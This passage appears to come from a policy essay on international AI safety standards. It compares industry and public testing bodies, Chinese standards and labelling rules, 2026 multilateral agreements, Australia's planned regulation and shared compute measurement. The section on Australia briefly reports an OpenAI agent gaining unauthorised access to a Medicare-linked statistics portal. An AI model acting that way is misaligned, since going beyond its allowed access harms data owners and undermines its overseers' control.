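Hassabis hopes that the American body will become the starting point for shared international standards. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American organisation as the judge of what is safe. Britain has a recent reason for caution because its AI Security Institute briefly lost early access to new models at the White House's request. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety standards* says it is unclear why China would pay attention to such a body.

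Other countries would also have alternatives to the Authority. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the competing efforts of the G7, the EU, the United States and the United Nations as a "cacophony". OpenAI, which backs the Authority, also supports Appia in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. An assessor in Seoul may find it easier to use criteria derived from ISO texts, on which South Korea's standards body can vote, than rules written by three companies in California.

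The companies can answer that foreign governments need not trust the Authority if they can repeat its tests. A foreign institute can do this when the Authority publishes its methods and the institute has access to the model. But it can't repeat secret tests of weapons knowledge, which foreign governments would probably most like to check.

### Two proposals for fixing the plan

Nguyen and colleagues concentrate on who writes the tests. They would split the work into three parts and fund each separately. AI companies would not pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", but industry would fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations, for example by pairing the security researchers at RAND with the civil-rights specialists at the Center for Democracy & Technology.

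Splitting the funding this way is attractive because the specialists' salaries, which most need independent funding, are also the smaller expense. Fifty specialists at $600,000 each would cost $30 million a year, which a government or a few foundations could afford. Running large models through thousands of long tests would cost far more, but companies could pay for that with less influence over the results than if they paid the salaries. Under the proposal, each company would also commit its money and its access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw one while continuing the other.

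The companies openly acknowledge that the tests are immature. A certificate for a model means little if the model changes a month later, so they would certify the developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead. This is sensible, but a developer can follow good procedures and still release a dangerous model, and someone has to be able to stop that release. The proposal is weaker here because its strongest tool is an agreement that the companies have to sign.

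Brookings focuses on what happens after the standards are written. It would involve governments and civil society in the process and make the standards enforceable. It would also extend them beyond safety tests to market conduct, including whether AI companies give application developers fair access to models and computing power. The proposal is modeled on two financial bodies whose standards have no legal force of their own but which countries mostly follow.

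The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its members inspect one another's laws and enforcement, and the Task Force publishes lists of countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere then apply extra checks to business with a listed country, which makes trade and borrowing slower and more expensive. An AI version might check whether each country supervises its developers properly, and members might restrict government purchases of models from countries that failed. Like the Task Force, it would put pressure on governments, so each country would still need a national regulator with power over the companies.

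The Basel Committee writes rules on how much capital banks need to absorb losses, and national regulators put them into effect. Central bankers from the Group of Ten countries founded it in 1974, not after the 2008 crisis, as Brookings says. The crisis led to the Committee's third set of rules, Basel III, which made banks safer in many countries. But governments don't always put the rules into effect on time. The European Commission has twice postponed the part on trading risks, largely because the United States had not adopted its own version and European banks feared a disadvantage. An AI agreement would be even more vulnerable to delay by the United States, since American companies build so many of the leading models.

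The two proposals complement each other, because independent specifications are of limited use if companies can ignore them, and enforcement would do harm if the founders had written the rules to suit themselves. Enforcement on the Brookings model needs a statute in at least the United States, which looks unlikely soon. Independent specifications don't need a statute, and the government can bargain for them. The companies want assurance that their cooperation is legal, and the Justice Department can give it in a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan as the companies describe it. Officials could say that they would look favourably only on a plan with an independent board majority, open membership and specifications that no AI company pays for. Britain's Post Office bargained in much the same way in 1904, when Marconi needed its land lines.

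## China's standards and the attempts at agreement among major powers

A Standards Authority run by three American companies would have little power over Chinese developers, whose government already tells them how to test and label their products. China also votes in the international bodies and wants to found one of its own. Any global standard therefore needs at least China's acceptance, which governments have tried to win in several ways.

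### How China makes standards

The Standardization Law, which China rewrote in 2017, distinguishes two main kinds of national standard. Those with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, and the state is supposed to reserve them for matters such as health, safety and national security. Those with the prefix "GB/T" are recommended. In WTO treaty terms, a GB standard is a technical regulation.

The Standardization Administration of China, part of the government's market regulator, plans national standards and oversees the committees that draft them. Two committees matter most for AI. TC260 covers cybersecurity and works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The other mirrors SC 42 and has its secretariat at an institute under the industry ministry. Companies, universities and state laboratories supply most of the experts, and in 2016 TC260 let some foreign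 companies join its working groups, but the state decides which projects go ahead.

A recommended standard can be hard to avoid. Since 2023 a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. TC260 published guidance on the assessment in 2024, and a recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed. Under the 2024 document, the company should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. A company could use another method, but it would then have to persuade the CAC, which controls its launch, that the method is adequate.

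This test is more exact than anything in the EU's Code of Practice, and developers know the pass mark, unlike those facing the NSA's classified threshold. A sample of 1,000 is also large enough to be useful, since a model with a true rate of 88% would reach 90% only about 3% of the time. But the document's list of 31 risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the state. A high score therefore partly measures how well a model censors its output, and is little evidence of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

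### The labelling rule

In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, supplies the technical detail. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

In China, an app that makes pictures with AI must mark each one with visible text saying that AI generated it. The letters must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels on a picture of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels. The app must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, in a field called "AIGC", with a code for the company and a number for the picture. For sound, one permitted label is the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

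The social media platform then reads the metadata. If it finds the hidden label, it tells viewers that the picture is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the man declares that he used AI, it marks the picture as possibly AI-generated. If he makes no declaration, but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the picture as suspected of being AI-generated. The man can ask the app for a copy without visible text, but the app's provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months, the same minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for logs.

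Regulators published drafts of the rule and the standard in September 2024, so the process took about a year from draft to legal effect. JTC 21 needed more than three years from the Commission's first request to its first published standard. The comparison somewhat favours China, because labelling a picture is much easier than specifying quality management for every high-risk system. Still, the Chinese agencies avoided the EU's problem of legal duties taking effect before the standards are ready.

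The labels are easy to remove. A screenshot doesn't copy the metadata, and cropping removes the visible text. The rule forbids removing labels maliciously, but this is unlikely to deter forgers. The company code and content number also make it easier for the authorities to trace who made a picture, which helps them fight fraud but also endangers satirists.

Foreign companies that serve Chinese users must write the AIGC field even if they already use another format. This adds little work, since a file can hold both. China has in effect added a format to the world's software without requiring anyone to drop another, and a national standard can usually achieve little more than that.

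### Do posts and proposals bring influence?

People who worry about Chinese influence on international standards often cite the number of leadership posts Chinese nationals hold and proposals Chinese companies submit. Chinese nationals served as president of ISO from 2015 to 2017, secretary-general of the ITU from 2015 to 2022 and president of the IEC from 2020 to 2022. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies had made every submission to the ITU on surveillance technology standards in the previous three years.

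Holding the top post at a standards body does not guarantee that a country's proposals will succeed. In 2019, when the ITU had a Chinese secretary-general, Huawei and its Chinese partners asked it to begin work on "New IP", a replacement for the basic protocols of the internet. American and European opposition stopped the proposal within about a year.

The United States runs the secretariat of SC 42 and nominated its first chair, Wael Diab, but he worked for Huawei at the time, so it isn't clear whether to count that post toward the United States or China. China has only one vote in the committee, so it needs many allies to pass a draft and far fewer to block one.

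The number of proposals is an even worse measure of influence, because Chinese local governments have paid companies for leading international standards, which encourages companies to start many projects. A country that gets three of its five proposals adopted, including the definitions everyone else must use, has more influence than one that gets 10 of 100 adopted, all on minor subjects.

Numbers do matter in standards meetings where few others take part. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards because they lack the staff to write their own, so an uncontested proposal on facial recognition can end up in a purchasing contract in Africa. China is now trying something similar with testing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Chinese state research academy used the ITU's July 2026 summit to invite organisations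 worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. If Western institutes ignore this invitation and offer poorer countries nothing comparable, those countries may adopt the Chinese benchmarks for lack of an alternative.

### WAPI

China tried a much more forceful approach with Wi-Fi. The security in early Wi-Fi was weak, and in 2003 China issued its own standard, WAPI, to replace it. The government announced that wireless equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI from December 2003, with some time for companies to adapt.

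WAPI's encryption method was secret, and the government gave it only to a small group of Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer therefore had to work with one of these companies, often a competitor, and probably show it technical details of its products. Security was a real problem, but this arrangement also pushed foreign firms to share their technology.

Intel, which made Wi-Fi chips for laptops, said it would stop selling them in China when the rule took full effect. Three US cabinet members wrote to Beijing to object. In April 2004 China postponed the rule indefinitely. Both sides had something to lose, since Intel wanted the Chinese market and Chinese factories assembled laptops that needed Intel's chips.

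China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC, where it competed with 802.11i, a newer security method from the IEEE. China did not publish WAPI's secret encryption method until January 2006. In March the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China complained that the IEEE's supporters had behaved unfairly, and appealed without success. 802.11i had a large advantage because engineers around the world had been able to study it for years and companies were already selling it.

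From 2009, Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and Apple and other foreign companies added it. China could therefore use its market to get its own standard installed alongside the international one, but it could not make foreign firms abandon the international standard, even in China, or persuade other countries to adopt a design they had not been able to inspect.

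A threat by an American AI company to leave China would put less pressure on the country than Intel's did, because China now has strong AI developers of its own and depends less on foreign models than it did on Intel's chips. A Chinese rule would also have less effect on American AI companies that barely sell there.

### Five attempts at agreement

Governments have tried several times to agree across blocs, or at least among many countries. None of the five attempts below creates an enforceable duty to test a model.

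| Attempt | Members | Evaluation, records and compute | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all UN members; 163 countries attended | No common test. The summary calls for more computing power and skills in poorer countries. | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries, including China | No published testing duty | The founding agreement sets up a body, with no clear commitments on AI |
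| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory tests before deployment and shared reports of serious incidents. Nothing on counting compute. | No |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Common evaluation framework, results in a standard format, incident reports | No penalties |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | The G20, if it agrees | Independent checks on developers and quick incident reports | Undecided |

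The Global Dialogue has the best claim to represent the world, because the UN General Assembly set it up by consensus. Its next session is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. But the participants wanted different things. Tanner and colleagues report that in the written consultations, governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on an international law blog, found that the statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. According to the analysis, access to AI technology is the one subject on which the forum could produce commitments. The United States sent an adviser who spoke about adoption and growth.

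China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 and which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Experts at a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as mainly for show. That may be too dismissive, because China offers its partners help with building their own AI, which is what governments told the UN they wanted most. If the organisation provides those partners with models and training, it could later provide tests as well.

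The September call goes furthest on evaluation. Its text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give "qualified evaluators" enough access to assess the risks. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the first signatories, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries a day later. The United States and China had not signed (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026), so the signatories were mostly asking other countries' companies to accept tests.

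The Paris Declaration of 9 November partly fixes this by including companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed, alongside Britain, France, Japan, Canada and five other governments. Google and Meta are not among the signatories. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and benchmarking tools. The promise is modest, but people can check within a year whether the repository contains comparable results.

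The declaration's other promises are easier to avoid. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in a country whose authorities have set none. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which commits them to little beyond what they already do.

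Britain wants to take the subject to the G20, which includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the Manchester Compact: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the wrong hands. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Britain has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. If the standards are specific, they will be more useful for the G20 to debate than principles.

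According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law. This delays the domestic law, and other governments may wonder why they should accept duties that Britain has not yet imposed on anyone.

American and Chinese officials have also talked directly, meeting in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either side to open a model to the other or accept a common test. The experts at the July 2026 meeting suggested starting with narrower subjects where both countries would benefit, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident.

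### Australia legislates alone

Some middle powers are moving to regulate AI without waiting for the major powers to agree. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties.

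*AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) lists six duties that frontier developers operating in Australia would have: keep security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, submit models to independent evaluation, report significant incidents quickly, publish a safety framework, and update practices as standards change. The government plans to legislate in early 2027. At the time of the announcement, there was no bill, no settled definition of who would be covered, and no scale of penalties.

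*Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) describes an earlier consultation that covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for frontier training. A regulator can easily check a data centre's electricity use because the site needs a grid connection, but electricity use would be a poor threshold for dangerous training. If an H100 chip and its share of the cooling draw about 1.5 kilowatts, a 30-megawatt site can run 20,000 of them. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. A site just under 30 megawatts could do so in only slightly more time, so Australia would need a separate threshold for training.

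Australia's main difficulty is its small market. A developer that dislikes the evaluation duty could release its model there late or not at all and keep most of its revenue. The government can reduce this risk by accepting evaluations that a competent foreign institute has already done. It already knows the methods of its partners in the Network of government evaluators. Companies would then have much less to gain by staying away, and Australia would still legally require them to submit to a test, which Britain does not.

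National laws can also help countries reach international agreement. If Australia, Canada and Japan each required independent evaluation but accepted the same report, a developer would have a strong reason to produce that report before anyone had signed a treaty. But if each country wrote its own test, they would create the splintering that Amodei warned G7 leaders about at Evian.

### One global body

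A single institution, of the kind the September call asks states to explore, could give every country a say and leave developers no lenient jurisdiction to move to. This matters because a dangerous model can do harm far from where it was built. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's science minister, argues that the UN could begin with a common baseline drawn from existing work, including ISO and NIST standards. It also proposes a trust fund so that poorer countries can take part. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) sets out a more ambitious version, a single framework with annexes that governments would negotiate. Annexes are sensible because governments could revise a testing method without reopening the whole agreement.

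The main obstacle to agreement is verification. The think tank Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it could choose to regulate at home. A global body without access to models would have to rely on what developers told it. The need for consensus would weaken it further. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) concedes that the UN's universality gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

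Chatham House expects durable rules only after a crisis has made inaction worse than cooperation, if they come at all. This is plausible, but rules written in a crisis are often hasty. Even a weak forum would be worth keeping if it meant officials already knew one another and had a draft ready when a crisis came.

### Blocs that recognise each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, China and the West would keep their own rules and laboratories but accept some of each other's test results. No government would have to adopt another's political values or create a world regulator. Developers would also avoid repeated tests. Without recognition, if five markets each required 30 days to test a model, one after another, testing would delay its release by 150 days.

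Governments already accept security certificates for computer products from one another's laboratories under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. The members are mostly friendly governments, and China is not among them. Even so, they automatically recognize only fairly basic checks or tests they have written together, and they are less willing to rely on one another when a mistake would be more serious.

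Trust is therefore the main obstacle. Each bloc has a reason to go easy on its own companies, and the two blocs test for different things. For example, a Chinese certificate certifying that a chatbot avoids forbidden political subjects does not help a British official worried about cyberattacks.

Open-weight models give countries an easy way to find out whether they can trust each other's evaluations. Suppose a British and a Chinese laboratory test the same open model on the same 300 cybersecurity problems and report success rates of 62% and 48%. The gap is much too large to be chance, so at least one laboratory has made a mistake or the two have used different methods. They can compare logs and repeat the test without either country giving the other access to a secret model. If they still can't agree on the open model's results, neither should rely on the other's results for a model it can't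 inspect.

The blocs also overlap. Kazakhstan signed the September call and has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on chip and mineral supplies. Some companies use both American and Chinese models. Countries with links to both sides could host the joint tests.

### Agreement on measurement alone

The least ambitious form of agreement covers only how to measure. In 1875, four years after their war ended, France and Germany joined 15 other states in the Metre Convention, which created a common bureau for weights and measures. The United States also signed, but it still uses miles on its road signs. Countries could benefit from a precise, shared metre without trusting their rivals' intentions or adopting their laws.

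Governments could start by agreeing on how to count AI training compute, including whether to include synthetic data and discarded runs. They could also agree on what a test report must state, such as the number of attempts, the tools and the margin of error, and on how logs record time. None of this requires access to model weights. The United States and China could use the same count while setting different thresholds, or none. Location checks on exported chips would be a bad place to start because China regards them as a threat. SC 42 is a natural place for the work because both countries already take part. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that workshop participants also suggested mapping existing testing standards and holding discussions before formal standardisation.

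One objection to a common measure is that it stops nobody from releasing a dangerous model. A harder problem, which the metre did not have, is that rival states will not share tests that contain hazardous knowledge, such as those on biological weapons. Nor will they share their best methods for eliciting a model's capabilities, which would also help an attacker.

Even so, measurement is the best of the three starting points. It requires the least from the two governments whose consent is hardest to get, and the other two starting points depend on it. A global body could not apply a threshold of 10²⁶ operations if its members counted operations differently, and two blocs could not recognise each other's scores without knowing how many attempts each score was based on. Hazardous tests can stay with national institutes and close allies, but the United States and China could send SC 42 a joint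 proposal on counting compute before either decides whether to regulate it.
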